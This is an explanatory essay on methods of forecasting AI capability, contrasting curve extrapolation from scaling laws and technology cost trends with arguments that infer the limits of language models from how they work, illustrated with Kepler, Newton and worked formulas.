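# Limits of statistical pattern-matching as a basis for predicting what AI systems can do

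## What a forecast of AI capability can rest on

A forecast of AI capability is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some later date, such as pass a medical exam or finish a month-long programming project without help. Officials, investors and laboratory heads plan around such forecasts, which can differ by decades. Forecasters disagree partly about method. Some extend a curve through the results of past systems. Others infer what the systems cannot do from how they work. A third group will predict little without a causal theory of why abilities appear.

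Every side of this dispute uses the phrase "statistical pattern-matching", which can describe either the AI system, which has learned regularities in text, or the forecaster, who has spotted a regularity in a series of scores. People often mistake an objection to one for an objection to the other.

### How developers train a language model

Most of the dispute concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights, and its basic task is to predict the next piece of text. Training starts from random weights. As the network is fed text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The error on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. In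 base 2, the error is 3 if that probability was one in eight and 1 if it was one in two. The training loss is the average error over many predictions, and lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result. The reward may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning,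 to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

The same report finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pre-training. This complicates plots of progress against model size, because size accounts for less of the recent gains than of the earlier ones.

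Most people care more about how well a model does downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions or writing code, than about how well it predicts the next word. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and its score is the percentage that a model gets right. Researchers dispute how well loss predicts benchmark scores.

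### Capability and score

A system's capability is what it can do under good conditions, which may differ from how it scored on one test in one set-up. Cognitive scientists make the same distinction between competence and performance, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. Its example is a child who may understand that other people can hold false beliefs, but who fails a test of this because the wording of the question confused her. Passing a test doesn't prove that a model has the capability either, because the answers may have been in its training data.

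People can change a model's score substantially without changing its weights. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) notes that a few worked examples in the prompt, or room to reason before answering, can correct errors the model makes when given only the question. Tools such as a web browser also help, as does scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. Further training does change the weights, but it can require very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger ones.

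A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where a model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a harness that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, and that run cost less ($19,000 against $26,000). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra reached 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*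 (2026) had already described the effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compression switched on.

Press coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside a score of 7.8% for Sol, which came from the standard harness (TNW admits to having made this comparison itself). A trend drawn through those two points would partly reflect a change of software. A fixed harness is better for comparing models over time, but the best available harness is better for testing whether a model can do something at all, because a low score in a poor harness is weak evidence of inability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to tell a model that lacks an ability from one that has it and failed to use it as a question that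 was still open.

A capability is also different from its use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. It separates the moment when a capability first exists, often inside a laboratory, from its deployment in products and from its effects on society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

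### Kepler, Newton and the three bases

Planetary motion illustrates the difference between the methods. Using Tycho Brahe's tables of observed positions, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He also found that the square of a planet's period divided by the cube of its average distance from the sun is the same for every planet. This ratio is 1 when the period is in years and the distance is in multiples of the Earth's. Kepler looked for a cause but did not find the right one, so his laws were fitted regularities, yet they predicted very well. Astronomers discovered Uranus a century and a half after his death, at 19.2 times the Earth's distance from the sun and about twice that of the farthest planet in his data. Kepler's rule correctly gives it a period of 84 years.

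Now take Io, a moon that circles Jupiter at a distance of about 422,000 kilometres. With the number that works for the planets, Io should complete an orbit in about 80 minutes. It takes about 42 hours. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the discrepancy. In Newton's version the rule reads

T² = 4π²a³ / GM

where T is the period, a the average distance, G a constant of nature and M the mass of the body at the centre. Kepler's number had the sun's mass hidden inside it. Jupiter is about 1,047 times lighter, so the period comes out longer by the square root of 1,047, roughly 32 times, and 80 minutes becomes 42 hours. Newton's law also covers cases that nobody has observed. If the sun had twice its mass, a planet at the Earth's distance would go round in 258 days. Kepler's rule has no place to enter the change.

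Kepler's rule failed for Io because the mass at the centre of the orbit, which had been the same in all of his observations, was different. Distance from the data did not cause the failure, since the rule held for Uranus, which lay far outside the range he had fitted.

Trend extrapolation forecasts by fitting a curve to past results and extending it, as Kepler did with the planets. It assumes that whatever produced the curve will stay in place. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a single scale of capability and finds that the best ones have gained about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Three more years at that rate, to October 2028, would add about 1.65 units. The paper warns that this projection leaves out the drivers of the trend, which could slow down, or speed up if AI systems begin to contribute to AI research.

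Theory-driven prediction, Newton's approach, starts from a causal account that specifies when a prediction should hold and when it should fail. A theory can still be wrong, but its failures are easier to learn from. When Uranus deviated from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravitation to calculate where an unseen planet must be pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that position. He also predicted a planet to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but that planet does not exist. The discrepancy turned out to be a case where Newton's theory fails and Einstein's is needed.

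The argument from mechanism is an inference from how a system is built or trained to what it will be unable to do. For example, an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, has a train of gears for each planet, so someone who looks inside can tell without testing it that it will never show a comet. A similar argument about AI is that language models only learn which words tend to follow which, and so cannot do something further, such as reason about causes. This kind of argument is only as good as our understanding of the whole system, which is easy to gain for an orrery. For a language model, developers know the training procedure, but the computations that training produces inside the network remain poorly understood, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

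### Fitting a curve and testing it

Suppose someone measures a quantity once a year and gets 1, 2, 4, 7.9 and 15.5. Steady doubling, y = 2^t, describes these points well. So does an S-curve that levels off at 256, y = 256 / (1 + 256 × 2^−t).

| Year | Measured | Steady doubling | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 16 | 15.1 |
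| 6 | | 64 | 51 |
| 8 | | 256 | 128 |
| 10 | | 1,024 | 205 |

Both curves fit every measured point to within about 3%, but by year 10 one is five times the other. The S-curve's formula includes the ceiling from the start, but the ceiling hardly affects the early values.

In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the points used to fit it. Here it gives no basis for choosing between the curves. It can also make a formula look better than it is, because a formula with more adjustable numbers will usually match the points more closely whether or not it is right.

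Interpolation estimates values between measured points, and extrapolation estimates values beyond them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an imaginary mechanical neural network at the court of Rudolf II that draws a smooth path through the recorded positions of Mars. The machine could estimate the planet's position well for a missing night between two observations. But a smooth path through old positions barely constrains where Mars will be ten years after the last observation, whereas Kepler's ellipse can predict it.

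A backtest is a stricter check than in-sample fit. The forecaster gives a method only the data up to some past date and scores it on what came after. A forecaster who chose both curves in year 2 would find in year 4 that both had passed the backtest. A backtest can distinguish them only once the gap between them exceeds the measurement error, and at year 5 the gap is only about 12%.

Real AI data raise the same difficulty. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the measurements behind a well-known exponential trend in the length of task that AI systems can complete. The S-curve matched the 15 leading models more closely than the exponential did. However, the paper notes that the fit is in-sample, that the two curves came from different fitting procedures, and that data alone cannot rule out either one.

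Forecasters are well calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance should happen. A single outcome shows very little about calibration, so judging it requires many forecasts that have come due, and there are none for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues add that a good record on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee a good record on distant and vague ones.

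### Two kinds of pattern-matching

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the planetary comparison on an AI system. They trained a transformer, the standard design for language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and some did not include the distance between planet and sun.

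Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. They gave the network continuous coordinates instead of thousands of unrelated bins and added noise in training to keep its errors from accumulating. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it formed internal representations of forces. The original failure therefore came from one way of setting up the network and does not show a limit on everything that learns by prediction. Both experiments used small networks trained only on orbits, so they are weak evidence about large language models.

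Vafa and colleagues suggest that an AI system may match patterns without having learned the law behind them. Benchmark scores could still rise from one year's model to the next, because a system can improve along a regular curve by learning a new rule of thumb for each kind of problem. Ge and colleagues question the forecaster's method, since the forecaster may have fitted an exponential to data that an S-curve fits equally well. That doubt would remain even if language models understood every word they wrote, because investment could fall and progress could slow.

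A critic who doubts a forecast because they think language models run on rules of thumb must also show that the tasks in the forecast differ from the training material in some way that rules of thumb cannot cover. That may well be true of some tasks, but it needs separate evidence.

### Who holds which position

The research organisations Epoch AI and METR measure trends in AI and extend them. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp of "scaling maximalists" who expect more computing power, with modest improvements in method, to bring human-level AI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Their examples are Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Members of this camp rely both on trends and on a causal claim that AI systems will speed up AI research.

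The best-known statement of the argument from mechanism is the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues coined for systems that produce fluent text without comprehension. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that models which generate text piece by piece lack world models and the ability to plan, and so cannot reach human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus is more sceptical, doubting how far deep learning as a whole can go.

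Those who want forecasts to rest on a theory are a less unified group. Ge and colleagues partly provide such a theory. Having found the data inconclusive, they model capability as the product of a base model and a separate reasoning skill, each following its own S-curve, so exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. Their prediction includes the conditions under which it holds, as Newton's did, though they claim only that it is plausible. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* addresses the more basic questions of what a capability of a language model is and what it would mean for two tasks to draw on the same one.

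Evidence can inform most disagreements about predicting AI capability. People disagree about whether falling training loss indicates which tasks a model will master, whether past scores can be used to predict when their trend will change, how well the limits that critics predicted have held up, and whether benchmark gains carry over to real work. Some forecasters have also put dates on their claims, and a number of those dates have passed.

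## The case for extrapolating measured trends

People who extend trends argue that a forecaster doesn't need a theory of intelligence. Life insurers work in a similar way. In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's risk of dying rises by a roughly constant factor with each year of age, and insurers could use this pattern to price policies long before biologists could explain ageing well. Insurers could not tell which customers would die, but the pattern described an average over many people. It also held for people outside the original tables, and insurers learned from experience how far off their predictions tended to be.

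Some trends in AI may have the same properties. The evidence is strongest for training loss, because researchers have fitted curves to small models and then checked them against much larger ones. This kind of forecasting has a longer track record in other technologies.

### Power laws for training loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights). They also varied the amount of text, which researchers count in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and predicts. When neither data nor compute held a model back, its loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

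L = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a fitted constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given number always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Here, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million or a billion parameters. Doubling the data multiplies the loss by about 0.94, and doubling the compute multiplies it by about 0.97 if the developer allocates the compute optimally. On a chart with logarithmic axes, each relation is a straight line, and the one for compute held over a hundred-million-fold range.

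The network's shape made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. This helps forecasters, who usually don't know the details of next year's designs. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the top of their range but noted that the curve would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

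L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite network, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. A and B set the sizes of these penalties, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from more than 400 training runs, on models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

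Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the first penalty is 406.4 / 4,870, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the second is 410.7 / 2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, the first penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34 (about 2.2) to 0.038, and the second by a factor of 10^0.28 (about 1.9) to 0.086. The predicted loss is 1.81. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the second model takes a hundred times as much compute as the first and halves the sum of the two penalties.

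Researchers call E the irreducible loss because even a perfect predictor could not always know which word the writer chose. "The capital of France is" has one likely continuation, but "she opened the door and saw" has thousands. These papers use natural logarithms, so losses of 1.69, 1.81 and 1.94 correspond to giving the correct token a probability of about 18%, 16% and 14% (on a geometric average). Nobody has measured E directly, so researchers estimate it as the value that the fitted curve approaches. It depends on the kind of text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. E limits how well anything can predict the next token, but it may or may not limit anything else.

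Hoffmann and colleagues also tested a practical consequence of the formula. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. The new fits implied that both should grow by about 3.2 times, and that the largest models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives it a parameter penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. The researchers therefore trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU's exam questions.

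The earlier extrapolation was wrong in one respect. Kaplan and colleagues had trained all their models with the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the weights shrink. That schedule made the loss after shorter stretches of training higher than it needed to be, which skewed the estimate of how to divide a budget between model size and data. Loss did fall smoothly as models grew, but a curve can be smooth because every run shares the same flaw, and this flaw was revealed only by larger and better-tuned runs.

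### How fragile the constants are

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they read each run's results off the position and colour of its dot in a published chart. They fitted the same formula to 240 of these runs and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Their B is five times the published one, but their larger exponent β offsets most of that difference over the range of the data, so quite different pairs of constants can give similar predictions. The table shows the loss each set of constants implies.

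| Parameters and tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion, 300 billion (Gopher) | 1.99 | 2.00 | 0.01 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1.94 | 1.97 | 0.04 |
| 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.13 |

Both sets of constants correctly favour Chinchilla over Gopher. They come apart further out, and the original prediction for the model with 700 billion parameters lies slightly below what the new fit treats as the lowest possible loss. (The new floor has a standard error of 0.03, so this is a disagreement between two estimates and doesn't prove the first one impossible.)

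The causes were a rounded exponent and a fault in the fitting program. The published exponent of 0.28 was rounded from 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens the rounding alone inflates the data penalty by about 13%. The fitting program averaged errors that it should have summed, which made it stop before it reached the best values. The same fault made the margins of error far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the original team probably had fewer than 500.

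The practical advice, to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, still holds. The original constants imply about 70, but two other methods in the same paper gave about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used and the corrected fit supports. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and confirmed the advice. A forecaster should trust the predicted loss near the data more than any single constant, and should trust E least, because it is a prediction for models of infinite size.

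*Skaling* (2026) uses another set of training runs to measure how a formula's error grows with distance from the fitted range. The error of the formula with the floor was about three times as large far outside that range as inside it. A rival formula had roughly half as much error inside the range but was hardly more accurate far outside it.

### Forecasts made before the result was known

Training the largest models is too expensive to repeat, so developers have a strong reason to predict how a run will turn out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such predictions. The first was of GPT-4's final loss, or error, on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. The company fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is an irreducible loss, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly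 after the run started, without using any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss was close to the prediction.

The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a programming benchmark in which models write short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It registered the predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information available before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the one group charted in the report and nearly as good for most of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

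The omission of the hardest problems matters because these are often the ones people would most like to forecast. Small models almost never solve them, and a useful curve can't be fitted to a row of zeros.

Extrapolation can also get the direction of change wrong. In the Hindsight Neglect task, models judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, in cases where luck made it turn out the other way. Among smaller models, accuracy had fallen as size increased, so extending the trend would have meant expecting GPT-4 to do worse still. GPT-4 reversed the trend, and OpenAI cites this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

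OpenAI's two successful predictions about GPT-4 extrapolated over a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in compute, which is a much harder test than fitting existing data points. But the evidence is weaker because OpenAI chose which predictions to publish and did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit.

More recently, developers have tried to make reinforcement learning equally predictable. Here the usual measure is the share of answers that pass an automatic check. It can't exceed 100%, so a curve with a ceiling makes sense. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study from Meta and several universities, used an S-curve, or sigmoid. In slightly simplified notation it reads

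R = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^s)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R_0 is the starting pass rate, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s is the steepness of the curve. With s = 2, close to the value for the researchers' recommended recipe, a model has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

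The researchers' longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for an hour). They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run closely followed its extension. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and extended it to 45,000, and it again matched the results well. When they repeated the recommended recipe three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 either way. The curves also helped them choose between recipes, because some that looked better early in training had lower ceilings.

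This was an easier test than OpenAI's because the curve had to extend only two or three times as far as the data, within a run already under way, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Some runs with small batches, in which the model learns from fewer problems at a time, kept improving on those test problems while their scores on outside benchmarks stagnated.

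The ceiling also depended on the training recipe. The chips that generate answers and the chips that adjust the weights calculate slightly different probabilities, and the mismatch disrupts training. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Rounding error had lowered the first estimate, so it was not a limit on what reinforcement learning could achieve with that model.

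### Backtests on other technologies

Language models have a short history, so advocates of trend extrapolation also point to other technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, and used them to backtest six proposed laws.

Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage every year, while Wright's law holds that it does so every time cumulative production doubles. Of these laws, Wright's gave the best forecasts, with Moore's not far behind. A third formula, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined the two. It fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors on later data, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

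The two leading laws suggest different causes. Wright's law is often taken as a sign that manufacturers learn by making things, whereas Moore's law treats progress as depending only on time. But production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially, and if production doubles at regular intervals, a fixed saving per doubling is also a fixed saving per year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and that when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction. A forecaster could therefore have used either law about equally well without knowing what caused the savings.

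Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of such a forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average change over the past m years and extends it t years from the latest value. If the shocks are independent and have variance K², the variance of the forecast error is

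K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from the t future shocks, each of which adds K² to the variance. The second comes from error in the estimated slope. The slope is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. Extending it for t years multiplies the error by t and the variance by t².

Suppose K is 0.2, so a typical shock moves the cost by about 20%. The table shows t + t²/m and the factor by which a typical forecast would miss, for a short and a long history.

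| Years ahead (t) | t + t²/m, 5 years of history | Typical miss | t + t²/m, 20 years of history | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 times | 1.05 | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 10 | 1.9 times | 6.25 | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 100 | 7.4 times | 40 | 3.5 times |

The length of the history hardly matters for a forecast one year ahead, but it matters a great deal at twenty years, when the uncertain slope accounts for four-fifths of the variance in the short-history case. The two sources of error are equal when t = m, so if a forecast looks further ahead than the data reach back, most of its expected squared error comes from the slope. These figures are optimistic because they treat K as known. A forecaster who estimates K from the same m years should multiply the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it for five years of history but adds only 12% for twenty.

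Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on the previous five yearly changes. The errors fitted the theory well once they allowed for successive shocks being similar. Some trends changed abruptly, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. The method also has a known error rate, which expert opinion often lacks. The paper cites forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Its own forecast gave about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

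The choice of technologies makes the result look somewhat better than it should. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including crude oil and nuclear power. They judged this from each technology's whole history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The backtest therefore shows how well trends continue in technologies that turned out to improve. It also tests only costs, mostly of chemicals and metals (the paper classes 39 of the 53 remaining technologies as part of the chemical industry). Applying the same error formula to an AI benchmark assumes that scores change as costs do, with similar shocks, and this assumption needs to be tested separately.

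### How far the case reaches

The case for extrapolation is strongest for averages over many tasks or predictions. Training loss averages the errors on an enormous number of tokens, so sudden gains and losses on particular kinds of text can cancel out. OpenAI notes that performance on an individual HumanEval problem may occasionally get worse with scale, even though the average over a group of problems followed a curve. A forecaster who can predict the average may still be unable to predict which problems the next model will solve.

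The claim also covers a limited range. A developer who plans a run with ten times the compute, using the same methods and similar data, can reasonably expect a fitted curve to predict the loss. Predicting when AI will be able to do an accountant's job requires more steps. Scaling laws relate loss to compute, not time, so the forecaster must also predict how much compute developers will buy. (Wright's law similarly requires a forecast of production.) The forecaster must then assume that developers' methods will improve at a steady rate and that lower loss will bring the abilities an accountant needs. Some forecasters avoid the compute prediction by plotting capability directly against time, as with METR's measurements of task length or the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. These series are only a few years old, so uncertainty about the slope soon dominates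 any forecast based on them.

Finally, the forecast should include an error margin based on how well the method has predicted data it had not seen. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws, along with trends in compute and investment, among the inputs that are useful predictors for near-term decisions. That fairly reflects the evidence on loss, but forecasts of human-level AI have no comparable track record.

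None of this evidence shows what happens when the driver of a trend changes. Moore's law and Wright's law make the same predictions as long as production grows exponentially. If factories stopped making solar panels for ten years, Moore's law would predict much cheaper panels by the end, while Wright's law would predict no change. Nagy and colleagues point out that production rarely fell significantly in their data, so the backtests could not show which law to trust in that case. People forecasting AI would face the same choice if developers stopped increasing their spending on compute.

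## The case for inferring limits from how language models work

Knowing how a machine works can sometimes reveal a limit that a fitted curve misses because the limit has not yet affected the data. A patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without building it, because the conservation of energy rules out every such design. Critics of language models have looked for a comparable flaw in them, one that more computing power would never fix.

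Their arguments share a form:

1. A language model learns the statistical regularities of text.
2. Some ability X needs something else, such as a link between words and things, a model of causes, a general rule, or a search through possible plans.
3. A bigger model with more text learns more regularities of the same kind.
4. Therefore no language model will have X, however big it gets.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Critics disagree about what X is and what it requires, so a reply to one critic may not answer the others.

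### Meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Such a system is trained on form, which is marks on a page or their digital equivalent. They define meaning as the link between an expression and what the speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language, and understanding as recovering that intention. They argue that predicting text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" because the training data contain the expressions but not what speakers intended to convey.

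Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and one of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

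They argue that more eavesdropping would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This step is doubtful, because the octopus would not need infinite memory if a rule could generate the replies. For example, an octopus that worked out how number words behave could answer sums it had never heard.

The argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose. In one example, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub and must then run a program. Colleagues objected that GitHub also holds unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner equipped to interpret the tests would have partial grounding. They also exempted systems that learn from labelled examples, and allowed that photos or interaction could supply some meaning. Most current chatbots have learned from images,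 human ratings or automatically checked answers, so the argument doesn't cover them.

The argument does not always clearly limit what a system can do. Bender and Koller consider models that learn to translate without seeing any text in both languages. They write that if these models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, one might conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. The argument would then concern only how to describe the models' success. But Bender and Koller also predict a limit on performance. GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" five times without giving eight, and they judged the problem to be beyond "any pure LM".

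LeCun instead bases his argument on the amount of information models are trained on. He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* in March 2024 that people rarely write down what everybody knows from infancy, such as how objects fall and balance. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports his estimate that a four-year-old has seen 1.1 × 10^14 bytes of visual data, compared with 0.9 × 10^14 bytes of training text for a language model. These figures count raw signal, much of it repetitive, so they don't show how much of what the child learned is missing from text.

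### Rules, explanations and new skills

Marcus made this objection before today's language models existed. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a small network trained to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which all end in 0. Given 1111, the network answered 1110, whereas a person who had grasped the rule would answer 1111. The connections that produced the last digit had only ever been trained to produce 0, and nothing the network learned about the other digits carried over. Marcus concluded that such networks generalise well to cases like those in training but unreliably to others, and that a true rule requires variables, symbols that can stand for any value. On this view, more training data would widen the range of cases a network handles well, but it would still be unreliable outside that range.

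That failure came from giving each digit its own connections. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so it won't necessarily fail the same way. Similar failures are still possible, because a network can rely on a feature that never varied in training.

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 New York Times essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull distinguish prediction from explanation. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall because of gravity, and so rules some things out. They argue that language models can learn that the Earth is flat as easily as that it is round, and that a language no child could acquire is as easy for them to learn as a human one, so they have no grasp of what is impossible. This argument is only a loose guide to what the models can do, since a system without explanations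 might still do a great deal of useful work. Kepler's rule, for example, predicted the period of Uranus without explaining it.

François Chollet, the researcher who created the first ARC benchmark, distinguishes skill from the efficiency of acquiring it. Suppose two people score 90% on a Portuguese exam, one after ten years of study and the other after two months. Their skill is equal, but the second person would probably learn Hungarian faster. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill on a known task with enough training data, so a high score is weak evidence of how a system will do on a task that nobody prepared it for. He can therefore accept that AI systems do well on every existing benchmark and still doubt a forecast of how they will handle new tasks. How much this matters for jobs depends on how often the work is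 new. If most of it is predictable, developers may be able to train systems in the necessary skills in advance.

### Compounding errors

LeCun's best-known argument needs no theory of meaning. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones. If errors are independent, and one error is enough to ruin the answer, the probability that an answer of n steps is correct is

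P = (1 − e)^n

| Error rate per step (e) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% |

A model with a 1% chance of error at each step would complete a thousand steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. According to PPC Land, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his September 2025 slides.

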